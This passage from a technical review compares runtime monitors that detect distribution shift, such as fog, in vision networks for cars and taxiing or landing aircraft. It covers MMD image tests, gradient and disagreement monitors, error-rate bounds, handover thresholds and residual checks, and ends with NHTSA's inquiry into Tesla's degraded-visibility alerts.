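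The objection still limits what can be inferred from an alarm. If a car drives through more junctions than usual, the network's uncertainty distribution may change even though every junction resembles those in the training set. The alarm would correctly indicate that the mix of images had changed, but it would not show that the network was in unfamiliar conditions.

A classifier of cats and trucks has no correct label for a dog. Regression avoids this problem when the shifted input still has a correct output, as a road in fog still has a correct steering angle. But uncertainty still doesn't reliably distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones, because a steering network can be uncertain at a familiar fork and confident on an unfamiliar road.

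Li and colleagues also argue that epistemic uncertainty doesn't solve the problem. With unlimited training data, uncertainty about a model's weights vanishes, even though unfamiliar images still exist. In their test with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as the training set grew. The same problem affects regression models with a fixed number of weights, as SNGP's behaviour with a million points suggests. It doesn't affect the runway's Gaussian process, because the variance of a distant input would stay at its prior value however many noon images were added. But this only helps if the network's features place foggy images far from the noon images, which feature collapse can prevent.

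They also argue that designers want a network's predictions to stay the same in fog, so using those predictions to detect fog conflicts with good design. This seems less serious for a vehicle's operator, because a missing alarm does no harm if fog changes neither the steering nor the uncertainty. The danger is a network whose errors grow while its uncertainty stays the same. Training the network to be uncertain on selected unfamiliar images might help, but in Li and colleagues' tests it reduced accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10 percent.

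### Comparing the images themselves

A monitor can instead test whether the images have changed, whatever the model predicts. Xu (2025), in *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, did this with real day and night photographs from in-car cameras. Xu used principal components analysis to shorten each image to a small set of numbers and compared the two groups using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

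MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

Here a and a′ are images from the first group, b and b′ are images from the second, and the kernel k measures how similar two images are. The result is large when images resemble their own group more than the other group.

With 1,000 images from each group, the average p-value over 30 repetitions was 0.03, so on average the test detected the shift from day to night at the 5 percent level. The shift also harmed performance. An object detector trained on 40,000 daytime images had a mean average precision of 31.8 percent at night, compared with 45.5 percent for one trained on equal numbers of day and night images.

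That is weak evidence from 2,000 images for a change anyone would notice at a glance. In Beckersjürgen's thesis, only about 15 independent detections would have been enough to tell day from night with the best uncertainty score. The comparison is rough, because the detectors and tests differed and Xu did not test uncertainty.

Xu also used a generative network to turn daytime photographs into artificial night scenes. Adding these to the training data raised the p-value to 0.15, which Xu interprets as a smaller shift. However, a p-value above 0.05 does not show that two distributions match. The artificial images raised precision to only 37.9 percent for the detector trained without real night images, leaving much of the loss in precision.

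A test on the images doesn't use the network, so it can detect a shift that doesn't show up in the uncertainty of a collapsed or overconfident network. Uncertainty is better at detecting changes that cover few pixels but matter to the task, such as worn lane markings, which principal components analysis of the images may discard.

Choosing other components is difficult without knowing the shift in advance. When Li and colleagues chose the number of components that worked best for detecting a particular set of unfamiliar images, the AUC of a distance score rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But components chosen for one set made detection worse on others, so a monitor tuned to detect night scenes might be poor at detecting fog.

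### The gradient of a forecast

*Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) describes a monitor for models that use the recent positions of nearby road users to predict where those road users will go. The true future path isn't yet known when the model makes its prediction, so an extra network forecasts the second half of the path observed so far from the first half. The monitor can calculate this forecast's loss immediately because the second half has already been observed.

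The monitor then uses as its score the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the input of the extra network's last layer. This measures how strongly those input values would have to change to fit the observed path. The earlier formula for a learned variance shows why this could expose misplaced confidence. Its gradient with respect to the prediction μ is (μ − y)/σ². For an error of 0.5 metres, the gradient is 2 when σ is 0.5 but 50 when σ is 0.1, so a mistake made with low uncertainty gets a high score.

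The method detected shift in recorded traffic (new cities, rain, sleet and snow) with an AUC of 71.0 percent. A model of typical features scored 56.8 percent, the baselines supplied with the data scored between 50.9 and 52.8 percent, and the loss itself scored only 51 percent. The formula does not explain the difference between the method and the loss, because a confident mistake also raises the loss.

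In a driving simulator, the gradient predicted collisions at an intersection one second ahead with an AUC of 96.1 percent, compared with 64.3 percent for a network that reconstructs paths. Computing the gradient took 3 to 4 milliseconds per step. But on another traffic dataset, unfamiliar manoeuvres often had smaller gradients than familiar ones, which De Vita and colleagues attribute to incomplete training. A gradient monitor may therefore need a two-sided test as well.

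The inputs were positions, so fog could affect the score only by changing how people drove. An uncertainty score from a network that takes camera images can respond to the image itself, before anyone's path has changed. It also doesn't require a second task with a known answer.

### Three monitors for landing by camera

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared three monitors for a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

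- A position monitor uses navigation sensors to check whether the aircraft is within the intended approach path.
- An image monitor checks whether brightness, colour saturation, pixel entropy and the amount of edges are within the range of the training images.
- A model monitor checks whether the network's values just before its output resemble those from correct detections.

They group uncertainty estimates with the model monitor because both depend on how the network processes the image. They did not test any uncertainty estimates, so the results are only indirect evidence about uncertainty.

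The test used 2,212 synthetic images of runways absent from the training set, with artificial fog, blur and noise added. The table shows the share of wrong and correct outputs that each monitor rejected, calculated from the paper's figures.

| Images | Network wrong | Image monitor: wrong / correct rejected | Model monitor: wrong / correct rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 20% / 19% | 20% / 8% |
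| Light fog | 24% | 37% / 41% | 21% / 10% |
| Dense fog | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

The image monitor was excellent at detecting dense fog but could barely pick out the images on which the network failed. In light fog, it rejected correct outputs slightly more often than wrong ones. The model monitor was at least twice as likely to reject a wrong output as a correct one, both in fog and on unaltered images, but it missed most errors.

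The image monitor is much better than the model monitor at detecting the fog itself. It rejected 95 percent of images in dense fog and 19 percent of unaltered ones, so an alarm triggered when at least three of four independent images are rejected would detect 98 percent of foggy groups, with a false alarm rate of about 2 percent. The model monitor rejected 17 percent of images in dense fog and 11 percent of unaltered ones. A test at the 5 percent significance level would need about 165 images to detect that difference 80 percent of the time. Comparing the full range of the model monitor's values might work better than counting rejections.

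In strong noise, the model monitor rejected nearly half of the correct outputs and hardly any of the wrong ones. The monitor checks the boxes that the network draws around a runway, and the network probably often drew no box, which left nothing to check. A monitor based on the uncertainty of each detection would have the same problem.

The position monitor caught 23 percent of the errors on unaltered images. It detects an aircraft outside the intended approach even when the picture is clear and the network is confident, but it cannot detect fog. All three monitors together caught 48 percent of the errors and rejected 39 percent of the correct outputs. Dario and colleagues recommend running the position and image checks first and using the model monitor on what remains. Under medium frosted blur, the image and model monitors together caught only 29 percent of the errors.

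## From an alarm to a control decision

An alarm for fog shows only that the images have changed. The right response depends on how the change affects the steering. In thin fog the centreline may stay visible, and the network may estimate the aircraft's position as well as on a clear day. A much smaller change to the images can cause a large error. If a jolt turns a forward-facing camera by 2 degrees, a point on the runway 30 metres ahead appears about 1 metre to one side. The network's estimate could then be wrong by a similar amount, although the images still look like an ordinary runway in clear weather.

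### Unfamiliar but safe

McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, give the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It might drive just as well under black ceilings, but a detector of unfamiliar images would show high uncertainty there. They wanted a score that rises for an unfamiliar obstacle and ignores an unfamiliar ceiling. Their method has four steps:

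1. An encoder network compresses the camera image into a short list of numbers, with some randomness.
2. A decoder network turns several random versions of the list back into images. It learned only from familiar scenes, so its images look familiar too.
3. A third network predicts, for each of these images, whether a planned series of movements will end in a collision.
4. The spread of the predictions is the uncertainty.

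When the ceiling is black, the decoded images may have ceilings of various colours, but the obstacles are in the same places and the predictions agree. When an obstacle is unfamiliar, some decoded images might show a wall and others open floor, so the predictions differ.

McAllister and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on real data from a remote-control car. The method improved the trade-off between how long the robot could drive itself and the share of crashes it avoided, for four ways of estimating uncertainty. The difference between the original image and the decoded one, a common measure of unfamiliarity, gave a poor trade-off.

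The method assumes that new scenes vary in the same basic ways as familiar ones, such as the position of the road, and that the encoder can still detect this variation. McAllister and colleagues do not guarantee this. They expect the encoder to drop features that hardly varied in training and the decoder to fill in typical ones. That would help in thin fog, where the decoder could draw the same road in clear air. But in dense fog, every decoded image might show the same clear road in the wrong place, so the uncertainty would be low.

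### Disagreement as a sign of harm

Other methods estimate harm for a whole group of images. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a monitor for classifiers. The classifier's last layer outputs a probability distribution over class scores, from which the monitor draws many slightly different versions of the predictions. For a group of 50 images, it counts the images on which each version disagrees with the classifier's main prediction and keeps the highest count. If three versions disagree on 2, 4 and 3 images, the result is 4 out of 50, or 8 percent. Repeating this on many groups of held-out images gives a reference distribution, and a new group triggers the alarm if its result is higher than, say, 90 percent of the reference results.

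The table shows the share of harmful shifts detected at a target false alarm rate of 10 percent. The comparison method is an ordinary deep ensemble.

| Data | Method | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of objects | D3M | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| | Ensemble | 33% | 52% | 68% |
| Tissue slides | D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| | Ensemble | 14% | 26% | 82% |
| Heart patients' records | D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% |
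| | Ensemble | 13% | 32% | 64% |

Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on a shift that hardly reduced the model's performance. They trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days, then applied it to later records. D3M raised fewer false alarms than the methods they compared it with.

The theory behind D3M assumes that the correct answer for each input stays the same, so it excludes concept shift. Under that assumption, a rise in the deployed model's error always makes more disagreement possible, because one of the alternative models is the rule that gives the correct answers, and it disagrees with the deployed model exactly where the deployed model is wrong.

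To avoid false alarms, a monitor needs the converse, that more disagreement means more error. The paper's proof requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is a limit on the total variation distance between the old and new inputs and ε is a limit on the models' error in training. But κ also limits how much the probability of any event can change, including the event that two models disagree, so no real shift can meet the condition. The guarantee against false alarms covers shifts that do not increase disagreement, but some shifts increase it without harming accuracy.

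D3M can also miss harmful shifts. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the highest possible disagreement is no greater after the shift than before it, the detection rate stays close to the false alarm rate, however many images the monitor collects. Feature collapse could cause this, because the versions all use the same features and differ only in the last layer. Nguyen and colleagues recommend making the original model as accurate as possible to make this failure less likely.

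D3M needs only forward passes and no stored training data, so it could run in a vehicle. A steering network would need a different definition of disagreement, such as two angles more than 2 degrees apart, and Nguyen and colleagues did not test one.

### A lower limit on the error rate

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, use uncertainty to calculate a minimum for the error rate. They designed the method for classifiers that keep adjusting their parameters to new, unlabelled images. The monitor flags every image whose uncertainty is above a threshold. By simple counting,

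error rate = flagged − flagged but correct + wrong but not flagged

where each term is a share of all images. In use, the monitor can measure only the first term on the right. Schirmer and colleagues therefore assume that

flagged but correct now ≤ flagged but correct in the reference set + wrong but not flagged now

Substituting this into the first formula gives

error rate now ≥ flagged now − flagged but correct in the reference set

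The developers can measure the last term in advance on labelled images. The alarm goes off when this minimum, less a margin for sampling error, exceeds the reference error rate by more than a chosen tolerance. Suppose the reference error rate is 8 percent and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, so the alarm level is 13 percent:

| Conditions | Flagged | Flagged but correct | Wrong but not flagged | True error rate | Calculated minimum |
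|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10% | 4% | 2% | 8% | 6% |
| Harmful fog | 30% | 5% | 3% | 28% | 26% |
| Harmless fog | 30% | 24% | 2% | 8% | 26% |
| Confident errors | 5% | 1% | 36% | 40% | 1% |

The method works well in harmful fog. The assumption fails in harmless fog (24 is more than 4 + 2), so the "minimum" is far above the true error rate and causes a false alarm. If the network becomes confident and wrong, the assumption holds and the minimum is valid, but it is so low that the monitor raises no alarm. Checking the assumption in new conditions requires labels.

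The assumption held in most of Schirmer and colleagues' experiments. The monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps when strong noise suddenly corrupted the photographs, and raised none on satellite images where the error rate rose but remained tolerable. It also detected a classifier that had collapsed to giving every image the same label. It failed with methods that adjust only a network's last layer, because these left too little variation in uncertainty. Replacing uncertainty with the distance to the nearest class's typical features fixed this.

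In strong noise, however, the assumption failed throughout the test for a classifier with fixed parameters. This matters for vehicles because a steering network's parameters are usually fixed too. Schirmer and colleagues left that case for future work.

The method also monitors the average error since the start, so it reacts slowly after a long clear drive. If the error rate rose from 8 to 28 percent after an hour, the average would take 20 minutes to reach 13 percent, even with exact error measurements. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the delays may be too long where a late alarm does much more harm than a false one.

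### Correcting the estimate with a few labels

Prediction-powered risk monitoring combines a cheap estimate of the error on every image with true labels for a few:

error rate ≈ average estimate on all images + average (true error − estimate) on labelled images

Suppose engineers use the uncertainty scores to estimate an error rate of 10 percent over 10,000 foggy images. They then label a random sample of 100 and find that the network was wrong on 30 percent of them, while the estimate from the scores for the same 100 was 11 percent. The corrected estimate for all 10,000 images is 10 + 30 − 11 = 29 percent.

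If uncertainty tracks error closely, the corrections are all small and a few labels give a precise result. If it doesn't, the result is still right on average, but about as imprecise as one from the labels alone, which here would typically be off by 4 or 5 percentage points. The labelled images must be a random sample of the same stream. For a taxiing aircraft, engineers could use precise satellite positions to obtain labels after each run. An operator could then decide whether to keep using the network in fog next week, but the labels would come too late for the run in progress.

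### A threshold that returns control

The simplest way to use uncertainty in a control loop is to hand over control whenever the uncertainty exceeds a threshold. In *Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control*, Lee, Saigol and Theodorou (2018) chose the threshold by trial and error in simulation. A network steered, and a conventional "expert" controller was ready to take over. Each trial earned one point for every time step under the network's control, plus a large bonus for completing the task. Without the points for using the network, the best threshold would have been zero, because the expert always drove better.

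The search drew several thresholds from a bell curve, ran a trial with each, fitted a new bell curve to the most successful ones and repeated. In the driving test, a simulated one-fifth-scale car drove at 5 metres per second and met an obstacle of a kind absent from its training images. The network's uncertainty rose, and the expert took over in time to avoid the obstacle. But Lee and colleagues noted that uncertainty rose "far later than would be ideal". At 30 metres per second, a car would travel six times as far during each second of delay.

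The expert controller worked from the car's position and speed, so nothing in the camera image could confuse it, but a human driver who takes over in fog has to rely on what they can see. The learned threshold is also fitted to the disturbances used in the trials, so a threshold learned from obstacles might be too high or too low for fog.

Harmless changes can also trigger a handover. In a second task, balancing a pole on a cart using a camera, uncertainty was extremely sensitive to the colour of a new object, so Lee and colleagues switched to greyscale images.

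### The probability of staying within 2 metres

Asaadi and colleagues took a different approach in their 2020 model of the taxiing system. They calculated the probability that the aircraft was within 2 metres of the centreline, which is what its operator needs to know. They used a dynamic Bayesian network, a model that updates the probabilities of a hidden quantity at each time step. The hidden quantity is the true cross-track error, divided into nine intervals, seven of which lie within the 2-metre limit. The model combines:

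- the probabilities for the previous position
- the vision network's previous estimates of cross-track error and heading, which determine how the controller steers
- the current image, from which 280 decision trees calculate a probability for each interval
- a yes-or-no signal that the image is an outlier

When the outlier signal is on, the model treats the image as weak evidence of the aircraft's position and relies more on the aircraft's previous position and steering. The chance that the aircraft is within 2 metres is the sum of the probabilities of the seven inner intervals. The model can also forecast this chance over six steps of 0.33 seconds, or about 2 seconds. Asaadi and colleagues chose this period based on how long the aircraft would take to run off the side of the runway after crossing the limit.

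Engineers treated the aircraft as no longer safely on course when the chance of it being outside the limit reached 30 percent. They chose that figure by judgement, to keep the aircraft on the runway without making it stop too often. Software then turned the probability into a command to continue, slow down or stop, using a simple model of how likely the aircraft was to leave the runway.

The table compares the Bayesian network with the taxiing system's own position estimate. The vision network had trained only in clear weather.

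| Test conditions | Method | Positions inside the limit recognised | Positions outside the limit recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcast, 12:15pm | Taxiing system | 100% | 1% |
| | Bayesian network | 80% | 99% |
| Clear, 11:45am | Taxiing system | 100% | 20% |
| | Bayesian network | 98% | 80% |

Under cloud, the taxiing system missed nearly every departure from the limit. The Bayesian network caught nearly all of them, but it also treated a fifth of the safe positions as unsafe. The paper does not separate the effects of the outlier signal and the decision trees. The trees had learned from images paired with true positions, so they acted as a second position estimator, and much of the improvement may come from them.

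The 30 percent rule would count the aircraft's position as safe when the model has no information about it. Asaadi and colleagues say that inputs unlike the model's own data lead to equal probabilities for all nine intervals. The two outer intervals then have a combined probability of 2/9, or 22 percent, which is below 30 percent. Probabilities in proportion to width would give the opposite result, because the outer intervals extend to the edges of the runway and are much wider than the inner ones. On a runway 30 metres wide, the chance of being outside the limit would then be 26/30, or 87 percent.

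### Residual checks during landing

A landing system can detect some faulty outputs from a single image by checking whether its measurements agree. Satellite-navigation receivers already do this with signals from different satellites. A vision network that locates several known points on a runway, such as its corners, also supplies more measurements than the system needs to calculate the aircraft's position. The system finds the position that fits them best, then calculates the residuals, the differences between the measurements and what that position predicts:

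test value = Σ (residual / predicted uncertainty)²

In a simplified case, four runway points each give an estimate of the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline. If the measurements were correct and their uncertainties accurate, the test value would exceed 7.8 only 5 percent of the time.

| Situation | Four estimates (m) | Predicted uncertainty | Best fit | Test value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
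| One faulty point | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 2.0 | 0.1 m | 1.25 m | 77 |
| All wrong by about 1 m | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 | 0.1 m | 2.0 m | 2 |
| One faulty point in fog | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 2.0 | 1.0 m | 1.25 m | 0.77 |

The system would reject the first output. It would accept the second because an error shared by all the points, such as one a turned camera might cause, leaves them in agreement. It would also accept the third because the predicted uncertainty is large enough to explain the differences. The system therefore needs a separate limit on the uncertainty of the final position.

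A residual check can catch confident errors that a threshold on uncertainty would miss, as long as the errors are inconsistent. It also doesn't need a deployment window, so it can reject an output before the aircraft acts on it.

### Distance travelled before the alarm

Testing a deployment window adds a delay, during which the vehicle keeps moving. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and 30 frames per second, a car travels 1 metre per frame, so a 50-frame window covers 50 metres. If neighbouring frames have a correlation of 0.9, the monitor needs 950 frames to match 50 independent ones, and the car travels 950 metres.

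| Window | Time | Distance at 30 m/s | Distance at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 frames | 1.7 seconds | 50 m | 25 m |
| 950 frames | 32 seconds | 950 m | 475 m |

A strong shift can trigger the alarm before foggy frames fill the window. In the earlier example, the distance between the distributions reached the alarm level after about 17 seconds, or 510 metres. Braking at 6 metres per second squared then takes another 75 metres. Driving more slowly may help less than the table suggests, because neighbouring frames look more alike at low speed, so the monitor needs more of them.

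A window test is therefore too slow to prevent a collision with a stationary lorry just inside a fog bank. It is better suited to decisions that hold for the next few minutes, such as the maximum speed or which sensor to trust. More urgent decisions require faster checks on single images.

### Slowing down, handing over or switching sensors

Even an accurate monitor may raise mostly false alarms if fog is rare. Suppose there is fog on 2 percent of drives, and the monitor detects it on 95 percent of those drives and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the others. Only 28 percent of its alarms would then be due to fog. If fog harms the steering on half of the foggy drives, about 14 percent of the alarms would indicate harm. Responding to an alarm is then worthwhile if the benefit when the shift is harmful is at least six times the loss the response causes when there is no harm.

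Slowing down is the easiest response to justify on weak evidence, because it has few drawbacks and the car can speed up again. With a reaction time of one second and the same braking as before, a car needs 105 metres to stop from 30 metres per second but only 50 metres from 19. Slowing also gives the monitor and the driver more time. But it does not correct a wrong position estimate, and a car that slows suddenly in fog may be hit from behind.

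Handing over to a human makes sense when the human can see better than the network, for instance on a clear evening unlike the network's training data. In dense fog, the driver may see no better than the camera. The driver also needs time to look up, understand the situation and act, so the vehicle should slow down in the meantime. An uncrewed aircraft on a runway can stop, an option that a landing aircraft doesn't have.

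Switching to another sensor can restore the missing information. Radar works in fog that obscures a camera's view, and satellite positioning can locate an aircraft on a runway whose markings are hidden. This requires the manufacturer to have installed a backup that does not fail for the same reason as the camera. A second vision network that uses the same camera, for example, would not help in dense fog.

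### The investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings

NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla shows the possible consequences of late warnings. The agency opened it in October 2024 as a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. Chakraborty (2026) reports in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* that the inquiry now covers 3.2 million vehicles and that NHTSA must complete this stage before it can seek a recall. NHTSA (2026) says the aim is to assess whether the software can detect degraded visibility and alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond".

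Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone in mid-2021, when it also introduced its system for detecting degraded visibility. According to NHTSA, Tesla started work on an update to that system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which the system gave a late alert or none. In each of these crashes, the software had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

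In its July 2026 letter to Tesla, NHTSA divides the delay into four intervals: from when an obscured view begins until the software recognises it, from recognition until the decision to continue or disengage, from first detection until the driver gets an alert, and from the alert until the system disengages. It also asks whether the car brakes, slows or steers before disengaging. A monitor based on uncertainty distributions would shorten only the first interval, if any. Early detection helps little if the alert comes late or the driver doesn't notice it. NHTSA asks why a 2024 update changed one visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

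The crashes NHTSA investigated are evidence that late detection is dangerous, but they do not show whether comparing uncertainty distributions would have given an earlier warning. NHTSA's documents do not identify the signal Tesla's software uses to recognise poor visibility, and the agency has published no comparison of uncertainty values in clear air and fog.

The letter also includes questions about needless responses: what Tesla changed to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the braking they cause, and whether those changes made the software miss more real cases. In a separate case, on 2 July, NHTSA ended its evaluation of sudden slowing, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). That suggests unnecessary slowing did limited harm in those vehicles, but it is weak evidence about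 sudden slowing in fog, where the driver behind has less time to react.

Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA does not appear to have closed the visibility case or sought a recall since then.
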